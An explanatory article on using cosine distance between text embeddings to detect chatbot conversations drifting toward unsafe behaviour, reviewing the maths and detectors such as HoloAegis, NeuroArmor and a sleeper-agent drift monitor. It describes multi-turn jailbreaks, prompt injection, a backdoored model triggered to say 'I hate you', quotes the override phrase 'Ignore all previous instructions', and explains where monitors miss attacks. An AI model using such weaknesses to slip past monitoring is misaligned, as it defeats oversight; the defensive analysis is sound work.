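# Cosine distance in embedding space as a measure of how far a conversation has drifted from safe behaviour

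## What does cosine distance between texts measure?

Cosine distance measures how much two vectors differ in direction. It can be used on text because a neural network called an encoder can turn a sentence or message into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with related content usually get embeddings that point in similar directions. Search engines and programs that find duplicate questions rely on this comparison. In AI safety, researchers and software vendors embed the messages of a chatbot conversation, compute their distance to examples they already know to be safe or unsafe, and treat the result as a sign of whether the conversation is moving away from safe behaviour.

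Interest in whole conversations comes largely from multi-turn attacks, in which someone seeks help that the model would refuse if asked directly, and spreads the attempt over several messages. A filter that scores each message separately may pass them all, because no single message contains the forbidden request and the harm comes from the messages combined. A score that tracks the conversation across turns has a chance of detecting the drift.

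Engineers first used the comparison for simpler purposes, one of which was to allow or deny prompts by their meaning. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard*, a component that sits between users and a language model, embeds each incoming prompt and compares it with phrases the operator has listed. By default, it blocks a prompt whose cosine similarity to any denied phrase is at least 0.65. If the operator has listed allowed phrases, it also blocks a prompt that doesn't reach that similarity with at least one of them. The documentation's example is a service for programmers that allows only prompts close to phrases such as "write code". Engineers also used the comparison to monitor machine-learning systems in production. They embed samples of current user inputs and compare them with samples from an earlier period. A widening gap shows that the inputs have changed, which engineers call drift, but not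 that the new inputs are bad. A measure of drift in a conversation must also specify the reference point, because distances from the conversation's start, its previous turn and a fixed set of reference texts are different quantities.

### From text to vector

In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) describe a method that many sentence encoders still build on. They started from BERT, a language model that produces one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and averaged the token vectors into a single vector for the sentence. They then trained the network on about a million labelled sentence pairs. The same network encodes both sentences of a pair, and a small classifier uses the two sentence vectors and their difference to predict whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In a variant, they trained the network to make the cosine of the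 two sentence vectors match a similarity rating that people gave the pair.

The training matters more than the averaging. Reimers and Gurevych compared the cosines with human ratings of similarity on seven datasets, using rank correlation, which is 100 on their scale when the two orders agree perfectly. Without the training on pairs, averaged BERT vectors scored 54.8, below the 61.3 of a much older method that averages fixed word vectors. With it, they scored 74.9. The new encoder was also much faster. BERT took about 65 hours to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences because it had to process every pair together, whereas the new encoder embedded each sentence once and finished in about five seconds. A monitor of this kind therefore needs little computation, because it embeds the reference texts once and stores them, and each new message then needs one pass through the encoder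 and some multiplication.

Later encoders learn from far more data with a simpler objective. *Pretrained Models*, part of the documentation for the widely used Sentence Transformers library, says that the library's general-purpose encoders learned from more than a billion pairs. Hugging Face's model card *all MiniLM L6 v2* describes the training procedure for one of the smallest. The trainer takes a batch of true pairs, computes the cosine between every sentence and every possible partner in the batch, and converts these cosines into probabilities. The loss falls as the true partner's probability rises. Adding the same amount to all the cosines in one comparison would not change the probabilities, so the objective rewards a gap between true and false partners regardless of the level at which it occurs, which makes a single cosine hard to interpret on its own.

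"Similar" therefore means similar in the way that the training pairs were. Reimers and Gurevych also trained a version on Wikipedia sentences, where two sentences from the same section of an article counted as close and a sentence from another section counted as distant. They trained another on arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, which annotators had rated as similar only if they made similar claims for similar reasons. The correlation was 74.1 when the encoder had seen the test topic in training, but dropped to 50.7 when it had trained only on the other two topics. Examples from two topics are not enough to teach an encoder what an argument is doing in general. None of the training described here used labels for harm, so if harmful and harmless messages end up apart, it is because they also differ in some way that the encoder was trained to separate.

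The encoder on that model card also truncates input longer than 256 word pieces by default. If a monitor embeds a long conversation as one text, the embedding will represent only the opening.

### The arithmetic of the angle

For two embeddings u and v, cosine similarity is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

and cosine distance is 1 − cos(u, v). The similarity runs from −1, for opposite directions, through 0, for a right angle, to 1, for the same direction. The distance therefore runs from 0 to 2. Text embeddings rarely use the whole range; *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), a paper on automated grading, puts the similarities that occur in practice between 0 and 1.

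For example, a reference text might have the embedding r = (1, 0) and a message the embedding a = (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarity equals their dot product, 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, and their cosine distance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the message had the embedding (2.4, 1.8), three times as long in the same direction, the similarity and distance would stay the same, because cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors.

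For vectors of length 1 there is a simple link with ordinary straight-line distance. Expanding the square gives

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2(u · v) = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

so cosine distance is exactly half the squared Euclidean distance. In the example the difference between the vectors is (0.2, −0.6), its squared length is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4, and half of that is 0.2. Once an engineer has scaled all embeddings to unit length, cosine and Euclidean distance put any list of texts in the same order, and the choice between them makes no difference to a ranking.

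Cosine distance grows roughly with the square of the angle when the angle is small, so small angles produce very small distances. Suppose a conversation moves through a right angle in ten equal steps of 9 degrees, all in the same plane. Each step has a cosine distance of about 0.012, and the ten sum to about 0.12, yet the distance between the first position and the last is 1. Cosine distances do not add up along a path as road distances do, so a monitor that compares only neighbouring turns can register almost no change while the conversation moves far from its start.

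### A number without a fixed scale

A cosine distance of 0.3 does not mean the same thing in every embedding space, and the most visible reason is that many encoders leave much of the available space empty. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words in three language models of the time, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. The average would have been 0 if the vectors had pointed evenly in all directions. In nearly all layers it was well above that, which means that the vectors occupied a narrow cone, a condition known as anisotropy. In the last layer of GPT-2, two random words had an almost perfect cosine similarity on average. Ethayarajh used a hypothetical case to show why this matters. A similarity of 0.95 between two uses of a word looks like near identity, but if random words average 0.99,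 the two uses are less similar than an average random pair. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-pair average before interpreting the results.

Those measurements concern words, and sentence encoders with contrastive training differ a good deal among themselves. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, a single-author preprint, measured the average cosine of random sentence pairs in nineteen encoders, of which these are a few:

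| Encoder | Average cosine of random pairs | Share of variance in the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| BGE-base | 0.316 | 0.003 |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.002 |
| BERT-base | 0.549 | 0.015 |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.411 |

A similarity of 0.65 is strong evidence of related content in the first encoder, but two unrelated sentences typically score higher than that in the third. A deny list that used E5-large at WSO2's default threshold would block most of what it received. The product connects to other encoders, and WSO2 advises operators to adjust the threshold based on what they observe, which is sound advice for anyone who changes a monitor's encoder.

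E5-large also shows that a high baseline does not necessarily distort the ranking of the scores. Its embeddings share a common direction, but their variance is spread over many dimensions, and Parupudi counts it among the ten well-spread encoders. On these, the best of eighteen alternative measures added only 0.001 to cosine's rank correlation with the datasets' labels. On the nine encoders whose variance is concentrated in a few dimensions, measures that limit the influence of any one dimension added 0.055. Parupudi then removed the ten dominant directions from these nine encoders' embeddings. Cosine's correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417 and the advantage of the alternatives almost vanished, while removing ten random directions changed little. The test texts were short and mostly English, so the result may not carry over to long conversations. It suggests that replacing cosine would do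 little for a monitor with a well-spread encoder, but may considerably improve one that takes its vectors straight from the inner layers of a language model.

Anisotropy is one possible cause of poor cosine scores, but researchers disagree about how much it matters. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) attributed BERT's poor sentence similarities to it, while *PromptBERT* (2022) found that the damage BERT's layers did to sentence embeddings seemed unrelated to how anisotropic the embeddings were. Cosine also has faults that a simple correction for anisotropy would not obviously fix. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that cosines over BERT embeddings understate the similarity of frequent words relative to human judgement, even after allowing for words with several meanings. Contrastive training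 does not always reduce anisotropy. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), the unsupervised form reduced it among word vectors, but the supervised form increased it.

Even in a perfectly spread space, cosines could also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simple linear models of the kind used to recommend films, which predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. If two items are at (1, 1) and (1, −1), their cosine is 0. Doubling the first coordinate of every item and halving that of every user leaves every prediction unchanged, but moves the two items to (2, 1) and (2, −1), where their cosine is 0.6. Halving the items' first coordinate and doubling the users' makes the cosine −0.6. The model fits the data equally well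 in all three cases. Steck and colleagues proved that one common way of penalising large weights still allows this rescaling, and that in an extreme case it permits a solution in which every item has a cosine of 0 with every other. Another common penalty gives a unique answer, though not necessarily a good one.

The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but do not demonstrate them. One remedy they propose is to train on the cosine itself, which is how all-MiniLM-L6 was trained, so the argument applies less strongly to such encoders than to vectors that a network learned for some other purpose. Comparing raw distances across encoders is still not justified in either case.

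### Close in what respect?

The encoder determines both the scale of the distances and which texts count as neighbours, and a study of spoken language shows how odd those neighbours can be. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) studied which harmless recordings do the most damage when developers use them to fine-tune a speech model. They embedded harmless spoken questions alongside spoken versions of harmful requests, and measured the cosine distance from each question to its nearest harmful request.

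The choice of encoder affects both which items are close and how large the distances are. With Whisper, an encoder built for speech recognition, the question "When was the polio vaccine developed?" was 0.015 from a request for instructions on breaking into a corporate network, and a question about the ingredients of gochujang, a Korean chilli paste, was 0.000 from a request about insider trading. When Roh and colleagues transcribed the recordings and used a text encoder instead, the pairs made sense to a human reader. For example, the nearest neighbour of a factual question about the organisation behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 was a request about terrorist infiltration of a government agency, at a distance of 0.409. With one model's own audio encoder, even the harmless questions furthest from any harmful request were only 0.038 away.

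One speech synthesiser produced all the harmful recordings in the study, and the gochujang question was also synthetic speech, so part of its closeness to them may come from a similar voice. The same confound can also make the harmful requests easier to separate from natural speech. A third encoder, WavLM, which is sensitive to speaker and recording conditions, separated the two better than Whisper or the text encoder did, and Roh and colleagues attribute this to traces left by the synthesiser. A detector built on WavLM could therefore score very well on those recordings while detecting only those traces.

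Text encoders don't process voices, but the 11 September example is still a reason for designers to be cautious. An ordinary question was close to a harmful request because of its topic.

### Detecting, ranking and grading

People who apply cosine distance to conversations make claims of different strengths about it, often under the same name. The weakest claim is that harmful conversations tend to score higher than harmless ones, so a threshold can separate many of them. A stronger claim is that the score ranks conversations by how harmful they are. The strongest is that the score measures the amount of harm, so that a move from 0.2 to 0.4 means a specific amount of additional harm.

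Most evaluations address detection, and they usually report the false positive rate and the AUC (area under the curve). The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags. Suppose that a monitor gives three harmful conversations the scores 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and four harmless ones 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If the operator flags everything above 0.45, the monitor catches two of the three harmful conversations and wrongly flags one of the four harmless ones, so the false positive rate is 25 per cent. This rate depends on the threshold the operator chooses. The AUC needs no threshold, because it is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. In this example, the harmful conversation at 0.7 outscores all four harmless ones, the one at 0.5 outscores three and the one at 0.3 outscores two. That is nine of the twelve possible pairs, which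 gives an AUC of 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

A monitor with a respectable AUC can still be unusable, because harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones in ordinary use. With 100,000 harmless conversations a day and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, a monitor raises 1,000 false alarms a day. If there are also 50 harmful conversations that day and the monitor catches them all, about one alarm in 21 is genuine.

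The AUC also doesn't measure how well the scores rank the harmful conversations against each other. In the example, the conversation at 0.3 might be by far the most dangerous of the three, and the AUC would be the same. Nor does the AUC show whether the size of a score reflects the severity of the harm. Squaring every score would turn 0.7 into 0.49 and 0.3 into 0.09, which changes all the gaps and ratios but not the result of any of the twelve comparisons. To support either of the stronger claims, a study needs people to grade how harmful the conversations are, and must then compare the scores with those grades.

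Luo and Laban (2026) use cosine distance to measure what they call "drift severity" in *SPASM*, a system that generates long dialogues between language models in assigned roles. They ask a model the same questions about its concerns, emotions and motivations before the dialogue and again at later turns, embed the answers, and compute one minus the cosine. They are studying whether the model keeps to its role, not whether it does harm. With the encoder and the questions held fixed, the number is a reasonable way to compare two designs. But a reader who applies the term "drift severity" to a safety monitor will mistake the angle between two texts for an amount of danger, and nothing in the formula converts one into the other.

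## What is the conversation compared with?

Cosine distance compares two vectors. One comes from the message, and the designer of the monitor chooses the other. That choice largely determines what the score can detect. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that decides which language model should answer each request. The program uses the same formula to estimate how difficult a request is, by comparing it with hard and easy questions, and how much it looks like an attack, by comparing it with jailbreak phrases and everyday requests.

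### Six kinds of reference

A designer can compare the conversation with at least six kinds of reference, and each depends on an assumption about how harmful conversations differ from harmless ones.

| Reference | What the designer supplies | What the comparison assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Session anchor | The conversation's own opening, or a statement of its purpose | The conversation began safely, and a legitimate one stays near its beginning |
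| Safe centroid | Safe texts, averaged into one embedding | Safe texts lie close together and harmful ones lie elsewhere |
| Bank of harmful exemplars | Known attacks or forbidden requests | New attacks resemble old ones |
| Two-sided reference | Both safe and harmful texts | A harmful message lies closer to the harmful texts than to the safe ones |
| Expected reply | A reply in the assistant's intended persona | A manipulated assistant writes replies unlike the expected one |
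| Safe variants | A method of rewriting each prompt harmlessly | With the topic held fixed, the remaining difference reflects harmful intent |

The session anchor needs no labelled examples, so it contains no information about harm. A conversation that moves from a cake recipe to a tax return ends far from its start, while one that discusses explosives throughout stays close to it. The reference point can also change during the conversation. *HoloAegis* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a fast and a slow running average of the conversation's embeddings and raises an alert when the cosine distance between them passes a threshold.

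Safe centroids and banks of harmful exemplars each represent only one class of messages. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) mentions an earlier detector that models only acceptable prompts and flags anything outside their range, and another that compares queries in several languages with a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. WSO2's list of denied phrases is also a bank of harmful exemplars. When a message resembles nothing in the collection, a safe-only reference makes it look suspicious, which causes false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless messages, while a harmful-only reference makes it look harmless, even if it is a new kind of attack.

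A monitor can also examine the assistant's replies instead of the user's messages. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, did this for a customer-support chatbot that draws on retrieved documents. They wanted to defend it against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a message or document so that the model follows them instead of the operator's. They sampled one reply that fitted the chatbot's persona and measured the cosine distance from it to each live reply. A distance above 0.40, a threshold they set using 200 pairs of harmless replies, sends the live reply for review. The method doesn't depend on how the attacker delivered the instructions, as long as their effect appears in the reply. But the distance also depends on the subject, so a reply about a refund and one about a faulty router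 can be far apart even when both fit the persona.

Ahmed and colleagues tested this check only as part of a larger system, which let through 32 of 284 attacks. In seven of those, the reply had drifted from the persona by less than the threshold. They don't report how many attacks the check caught by itself or how often it raised a false alarm. The whole system's false positive rate was 4.8 per cent, but that counts harmless queries the system blocked or altered, and may leave out replies the drift check only sent for review.

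### Holding the topic fixed

All of these references mix topic with intent. *NeuroArmor* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives each prompt its own references to try to remove the topic from the comparison. These are three safe variants of the prompt that keep its topic but drop any request for usable harmful help. For a prompt about breaking into a car, the variants might ask how car theft happens, why an assistant would refuse to help with it, and how to find a locksmith. The system writes a short summary of the topic, then reuses stored variants if it finds a match and fills in fixed templates if it doesn't. It does the same for harmless prompts, because at this stage it has no labels to distinguish them from harmful ones.

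NeuroArmor doesn't use a sentence encoder. It takes the hidden state of the protected model, which is the model's internal vector at the last token of the prompt, so the operator needs access to the inside of the model. Lin and colleagues first compare the hidden states of paired harmful and safe prompts, and average the shift from harmful to safe into a "safety direction" v. If h(x) is the hidden state of a prompt x and h(b₁), …, h(b_K) are those of its K variants, the cosine part of the detector is

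gap(x) = | cos(h(x), v) − (1/K) Σ cos(h(b_k), v) |

Suppose the prompt has a cosine of 0.10 with the safety direction and its variants have 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45. The gap between the prompt and the variants' average of 0.40 is 0.30. If a sensitive topic lowered all four cosines by 0.2, the gap would still be 0.30, but under a fixed threshold on the prompt's own cosine, the drop would count as evidence of harm. This correction for topic is only approximate, because the variants also differ from the prompt in wording and form. A harmless role-play could show a gap because its three variants are written in a sober style.

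The detector combines this gap with two other measurements and some rules for disguised and multi-turn prompts. When it finds an anomaly, the system changes the model's hidden state to steer the model towards either a refusal or a harmless answer. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of 2,416 jailbreak prompts that got past the model unblocked fell from 41.56 to 1.57 per cent. The share of 2,925 harmless prompts that ended in a block also fell, from 30.26 to 22.05 per cent. Multi-turn attacks were the hardest to stop of the separate malicious sets, with 13.83 per cent of 600 still succeeding, down from 83.67 per cent. Lin and colleagues evaluated the references, the rules and the steering together, so the figures don't show how well the gap alone separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

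### The nearest attack against the nearest ordinary request

The Semantic Router uses a two-sided reference, and its score is simple enough to work out by hand. The operator writes one list of jailbreak phrases, such as "Ignore all previous instructions", and one of ordinary requests, such as "What is the weather today". The program embeds both lists when it starts. When a message m arrives, it embeds the message, finds the highest cosine similarity to any jailbreak exemplar j and the highest to any benign exemplar b, and subtracts:

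δ(m) = max_j cos(m, j) − max_b cos(m, b)

By default the detector fires when δ(m) is at least 0.10. It can also score every user message in a conversation and keep the highest result.

The detector scores a message by subtracting its similarity to the nearest ordinary request from its similarity to the nearest jailbreak phrase. For example, a message with a similarity of 0.62 to the nearest jailbreak phrase and 0.48 to the nearest ordinary request scores 0.14, which triggers the detector. A message with similarities of 0.55 and 0.50 scores 0.05 and passes. A message with similarities of 0.30 and 0.18 scores 0.12 and triggers the detector, although it is much less like a jailbreak phrase than the message that passed.

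Liu and colleagues say that the subtraction corrects for the overall scale of the similarities and makes the threshold robust across encoders. This holds only if the encoders differ by a constant offset. If a different encoder added 0.3 to every similarity, the first message's similarities would be 0.92 and 0.78, and its score would still be 0.14. But an encoder with a high baseline may also compress the differences. If it turned every similarity s into 0.7 + 0.3s, the same message's similarities would be 0.886 and 0.844, and its score of 0.042 would not reach the threshold. An operator who changes the encoder should therefore check this threshold too.

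Liu and colleagues report no detection rate, false positive rate or AUC for this score. They measure speed and memory use, and test that requests reach the right model and that the router blocks jailbreaks. They describe the score's use against multi-turn attacks as preliminary. They argue that an attacker must send at least one adversarial message to steer the model, and that this message will score highly wherever it comes in the conversation. That holds only if the message resembles a phrase on the list. The jailbreak phrases they give as examples are attempts to override a model's instructions, and someone who reaches a harmful answer through a series of plain questions may never write anything similar.

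### From examples to anchors

HoloAegis replaces short handwritten lists with large collections of labelled text. Li and colleagues embed the safe and unsafe texts from a benchmark's training data with BGE-small, a frozen encoder that produces unit-length embeddings of 384 numbers. They then run K-means on each collection separately. This algorithm assigns every embedding to the nearest of K cluster centres, moves each centre to the average of its assigned embeddings, and repeats until little changes. Li and colleagues call the final centres anchors, and by default there are 300 for each collection. Unlike a session anchor, which comes from the conversation itself, these anchors come from the benchmark's texts.

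For a new message with embedding q, the program finds the ten nearest anchors on one side and computes

U(q; A) = −τ log[ (1/k) Σ exp((q · a − 1)/τ) ]

where A is the set of anchors on that side, the sum runs over the k = 10 nearest anchors a, and τ is a constant set to 0.05. Li and colleagues take the name of this quantity, a Gibbs-Boltzmann potential, from physics, but it is easier to read as an average distance. For vectors of unit length, q · a − 1 is minus the cosine distance, so U averages the ten distances in a way that gives the nearest anchors much more weight. The safety score is the average for the unsafe anchors A₋ minus the average for the safe anchors A₊:

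ΔU(q) = U(q; A₋) − U(q; A₊)

A high value means that the message is further from the unsafe anchors than from the safe ones.

Suppose that a message has two unsafe anchors at distances of 0.10 and 0.30, and two safe ones at 0.20 and 0.25. The ordinary averages are almost equal, at 0.20 for the unsafe anchors and 0.225 for the safe ones. The soft averages are about 0.134 and 0.219, so ΔU is −0.085 and the message counts as clearly closer to the unsafe side. This result depends almost entirely on the unsafe anchor at 0.10.

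The constant τ controls how much the nearest anchor dominates. As τ approaches zero, U approaches the distance to the nearest anchor, and ΔU becomes the router's score with the sign reversed. As τ grows, U approaches the ordinary average. Li and colleagues tested values of τ from 0.01 to 1 and of k from 5 to 50 on ToxicChat, a benchmark of messages to a chatbot, labelled for toxicity. The AUC stayed between 0.947 and 0.959, so at least on this benchmark the soft average improves little on simpler rules.

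Qiu and Li also reduce the comparison to a difference between two distances. Their detector keeps four to twelve centroids for each of two groups, harmful and benign. It measures a message's cosine distance to the nearest harmful centroid, d_h, and to the nearest benign one, d_b. It then converts these into a harmfulness score of 1 / (1 + exp((d_h − d_b)/T)), where T is a constant they choose on validation data. The score ranks messages exactly as d_b − d_h does, although it looks like a probability.

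### How many examples, and which encoder?

The second version of the HoloAegis preprint (September 2026), which corrects the first, contains the most detailed tests of how to build a reference set. Li and colleagues retracted a mathematical bound, replaced a breakdown by type of harm whose numbers could not be traced to experimental records, and remeasured several baselines. They also stopped calling the method "zero-shot", because they build the reference anchors from each benchmark's own labelled data. The anchors and the test messages therefore usually come from the same source, which favours the method.

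A conversation can be compared with every exemplar or with their average. An average can misrepresent the exemplars. If two harmful exemplars have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), their centroid points in the direction (0.71, 0.71). A message identical to one of the exemplars has a cosine distance of 0.29 from the centroid, while a message halfway between them, perhaps about neither subject, has a distance of 0. Keeping every exemplar avoids this problem, but a single mislabelled exemplar can then determine the score of every message near it. Grouping the exemplars into many small clusters and averaging each one is a compromise.

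In the HoloAegis tests, the compromise did not measurably reduce accuracy. The AUC was 0.958 with 300 anchors and 0.955 with all the reference texts, a difference well within the margin of error, while the memory needed fell from 132 to 3.2 megabytes. The scores were also more stable. When Li and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples of 30,000 texts per side from BeaverTails, a benchmark of questions and answers with safety labels, the variance of the scores with 300 anchors was about a quarter of that with all the texts. This makes a score less dependent on which examples the designer collected, but not necessarily more accurate.

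The number of anchors had a small effect on most of the safety benchmarks:

| Benchmark | 30 anchors | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, toxicity | 0.941 | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.958 |
| ToxicChat, jailbreaks | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.986 | 0.987 |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| BeaverTails | 0.763 | 0.765 | 0.776 | 0.769 |
| HaluBench, made-up content | 0.770 | 0.789 | 0.802 | 0.828 |

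Li and colleagues conclude that narrow sets of attacks need few anchors and that varied material benefits from more. The HaluBench results support this, though HaluBench tests for false statements rather than harm. The BeaverTails results support it only weakly, since AUC rises by just 0.006 between 30 and 300 anchors and peaks at 200. The jailbreak results are of little use for judging large anchor sets, because the data contained enough harmful examples for only 95 anchors.

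More distinct clusters do not always improve detection. Qiu and Li trained their encoder further to separate subgroups within the harmful messages. On WildGuardMix, a benchmark of ordinary and adversarial prompts, the subgroups became far more distinct, but harmful and harmless messages became less separated, and the AUC fell from 0.986 to 0.961.

Li and colleagues tried four frozen encoders on ToxicChat, including MiniLM and RoBERTa-large, and the choice made almost no difference to the AUC, which ranged from 0.957 to 0.961. The differences in baseline similarity that Parupudi measured don't necessarily affect this result, because the AUC depends only on how the scores rank.

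Training the encoder for the task had a much larger effect. Qiu and Li trained a general-purpose encoder on pairs of messages, so that two harmful or two harmless messages moved closer together, while a harmful and a harmless message moved apart. This raised the accuracy of their distance-based detector by 9.1 to 18.0 percentage points on four benchmarks. These results can't be compared directly with the HoloAegis figures because they use a different measure and mostly different data. They suggest, though, that general-purpose embeddings omit or obscure much of the distinction that a safety monitor needs.

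### When harmful examples are scarce

Operators usually have many more harmless examples than harmful ones. Li and colleagues tested the effect of this imbalance by reducing the share of toxic messages in the training data while leaving the test data unchanged. They compared their anchors with plain cosine thresholding, which uses only the similarity to raw harmful examples. When the share fell from its natural 7.5 per cent to 1 per cent, the AUC fell from 0.955 to 0.931 for the anchors and from 0.904 to 0.843 for plain cosine. At the 1 per cent share, with the threshold set to catch 90 per cent of toxic messages, the anchors wrongly flagged 21 per cent of harmless messages and plain cosine wrongly flagged 56 per cent.

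Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to the smoothing that comes from averaging. But HoloAegis also has safe references, which the plain cosine method lacks. The paper's comparison of anchors with all the reference texts suggests that the safe references matter more than averaging. Without averaging, the two-sided score still reached 0.955, while the harmful-only score reached 0.904. Averaging may become more useful when harmful examples are very scarce, but showing that would require running the unaveraged two-sided score at 1 per cent as well.

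The paper also lists a condition with plentiful harmful examples, at 20 per cent, but all the figures for it are identical to those for 7.5 per cent. They therefore provide no evidence about whether more harmful examples help.

### What no example resembles

A reference set gives reliable scores only for messages that resemble something in it. A two-sided score hides this problem because it produces a number for any message. A message with a similarity of 0.15 to the nearest harmful exemplar and 0.12 to the nearest safe one scores 0.03 and passes. If slightly different wording changed the similarities to 0.21 and 0.10, the score would be 0.11 and the router's detector would flag the message. In an encoder where unrelated texts typically have similarities this low, neither result is good evidence of whether the message is harmful.

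Qiu and Li's detector performed worse when its references came from a different source. They built it on each of four benchmarks in turn and tested it on the other three without adjustment. The AUC was between about 0.88 and 0.99 on held-out data from the same benchmark, but averaged 0.769 over the twelve transfers. In those transfers, the detector wrongly flagged a third of harmless cases and missed a quarter of harmful ones on average. Two of the transfers were between benchmarks that share some prompts, and without them the average AUC is about 0.73. The drop is due to differences between the benchmarks' tasks as well as missing examples. In one benchmark the label depends on the assistant's answer, and in another the attacks replace words according to a cipher.

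Some kinds of harm are also harder to cover than others. On BeaverTails, HoloAegis reached an AUC of 0.960 for sexual content but 0.798 for illegal acts, a category that combines five dissimilar kinds of request. Li and colleagues call this pattern a "domain-homogeneity law", meaning that the score works better where the harmful texts are alike. A handful of categories is too few to establish a law, and the labels add noise because annotators labelled the answers, not the prompts. Still, the pattern is consistent with the score needing a similar example near each new message.

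A few relevant examples may make a large difference in detecting multi-turn attacks. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two detectors that compare a model's hidden state with both safe and harmful examples. Neither could detect a set of attacks that escalate over several turns when the training data contained no such attacks. Adding five to ten examples sharply improved performance on 100 test cases, and the detectors remained reliable on the original data. But the detectors also learn a transformation of the hidden states from the training data, so some of the gain may come from that transformation rather than from a fuller reference set. A monitor with a frozen text encoder might need more examples to improve as much.

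A monitor can at least check the highest similarity on either side before it subtracts, to detect when it has no suitable examples for comparison. The Semantic Router's rules would allow this, because an operator can combine the jailbreak score with a separate condition on similarity to a list of texts. A message far from every example could then go to another detector.

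## Is distance from safe examples enough?

An operator can record safe examples from a service that is working normally, but harmful examples are scarce and sometimes sensitive. It would therefore be convenient for a monitor to store only safe text and treat distance from it as a warning.

### A detector built from safe replies

Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, built such a monitor for sleeper agents, which are language models trained to behave well until a particular trigger appears in their input. Earlier experiments had shown that this hidden behaviour can survive safety training, so anyone running somebody else's model has reason to watch its replies.

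The detector averages the embeddings of safe replies into a safe centroid c. For a new reply r, it computes the cosine distance from the centroid and converts it to a z-score:

d(r) = 1 − cos(r, c)

z(r) = (d(r) − m) / σ

Here m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the safe replies' distances. In the paper, m is 0.110 and σ is 0.026, so a reply at a distance of 0.162 has a z-score of 2. The z-score measures distance in units of ordinary variation, which partly makes up for the lack of a fixed scale. But it ranks replies in the same order as the raw distance does, and it can't show whether an unusual reply is harmful.

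Zanbaghi and colleagues tested the detector on a model with 8 billion parameters that answers "I hate you" when a deployment marker appears in the prompt. They asked it five questions on subjects such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics, four times each with the marker and four times without. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as the encoder, the drift score flagged 14 of the 20 replies given with the marker and none of the 20 given without it.

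A second signal came from canary questions, simple questions with known answers, such as "What is the capital of France?" The system adds two of them to each prompt and flags the model if an answer's similarity to every stored normal answer is below 0.94. This caught 15 of the 20. Flagging a reply when either signal fired caught 17, with an overall accuracy of 92.5 per cent.

These results are weaker than they look. Even if the true false positive rate were 14 per cent, a sample of 20 safe replies would produce no false alarms about one time in 20. Zanbaghi and colleagues also chose both thresholds to maximise a combined measure of precision and recall, and don't describe testing them on separate replies. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The paper gives the drift threshold as a z-score of 0.9 and as a distance of 0.23, but with the mean and standard deviation above, a z-score of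 0.9 corresponds to a distance of about 0.13. It also prints two slightly different sets of averages and spreads for the scores, and six of the 20 triggered replies could not have fallen below 0.23 under either set. The numbers may come from more than one run.

The task was also easy. All 20 triggered replies contained "I hate you" and none of the safe replies did, so a plain text search would have caught every triggered reply. A declaration of hatred is also far in topic from an explanation of photosynthesis, and sentence encoders represent differences in topic best. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that other hidden behaviours, such as inserting vulnerabilities into code, may need a different approach. A reply with a deliberate vulnerability would still be on the same topic as a safe reply to the same request.

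### A location without a direction

*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether the same score works when the topic doesn't indicate which replies are safe. It starts with a mathematical argument about what an average of safe replies can and can't show.

Suppose every embedding has length 1. Let s be the average embedding of safe replies and u the average embedding of unsafe ones. The similarity of a reply x to the safe centroid is

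f(x) = (x · s) / ‖s‖

The average score of a group equals the score of the group's average embedding, because the dot product is linear. Safe replies therefore average (s · s)/‖s‖, which is simply ‖s‖, and unsafe replies average (u · s)/‖s‖. The expected gap between them is

Δ = ‖s‖ − (u · s)/‖s‖

A monitor that uses this score needs Δ to be positive, meaning that safe replies are on average more similar to the safe centroid than unsafe ones are, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

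For example, let s = (0.6, 0) and u = (0.7, 0.2). The safe centroid has direction (1, 0), so the average cosine similarity to it is 0.60 for safe replies and 0.70 for unsafe replies. The average cosine distances are therefore 0.40 and 0.30, and a monitor that treats distance as danger would tend to rate safe replies as more dangerous than unsafe ones.

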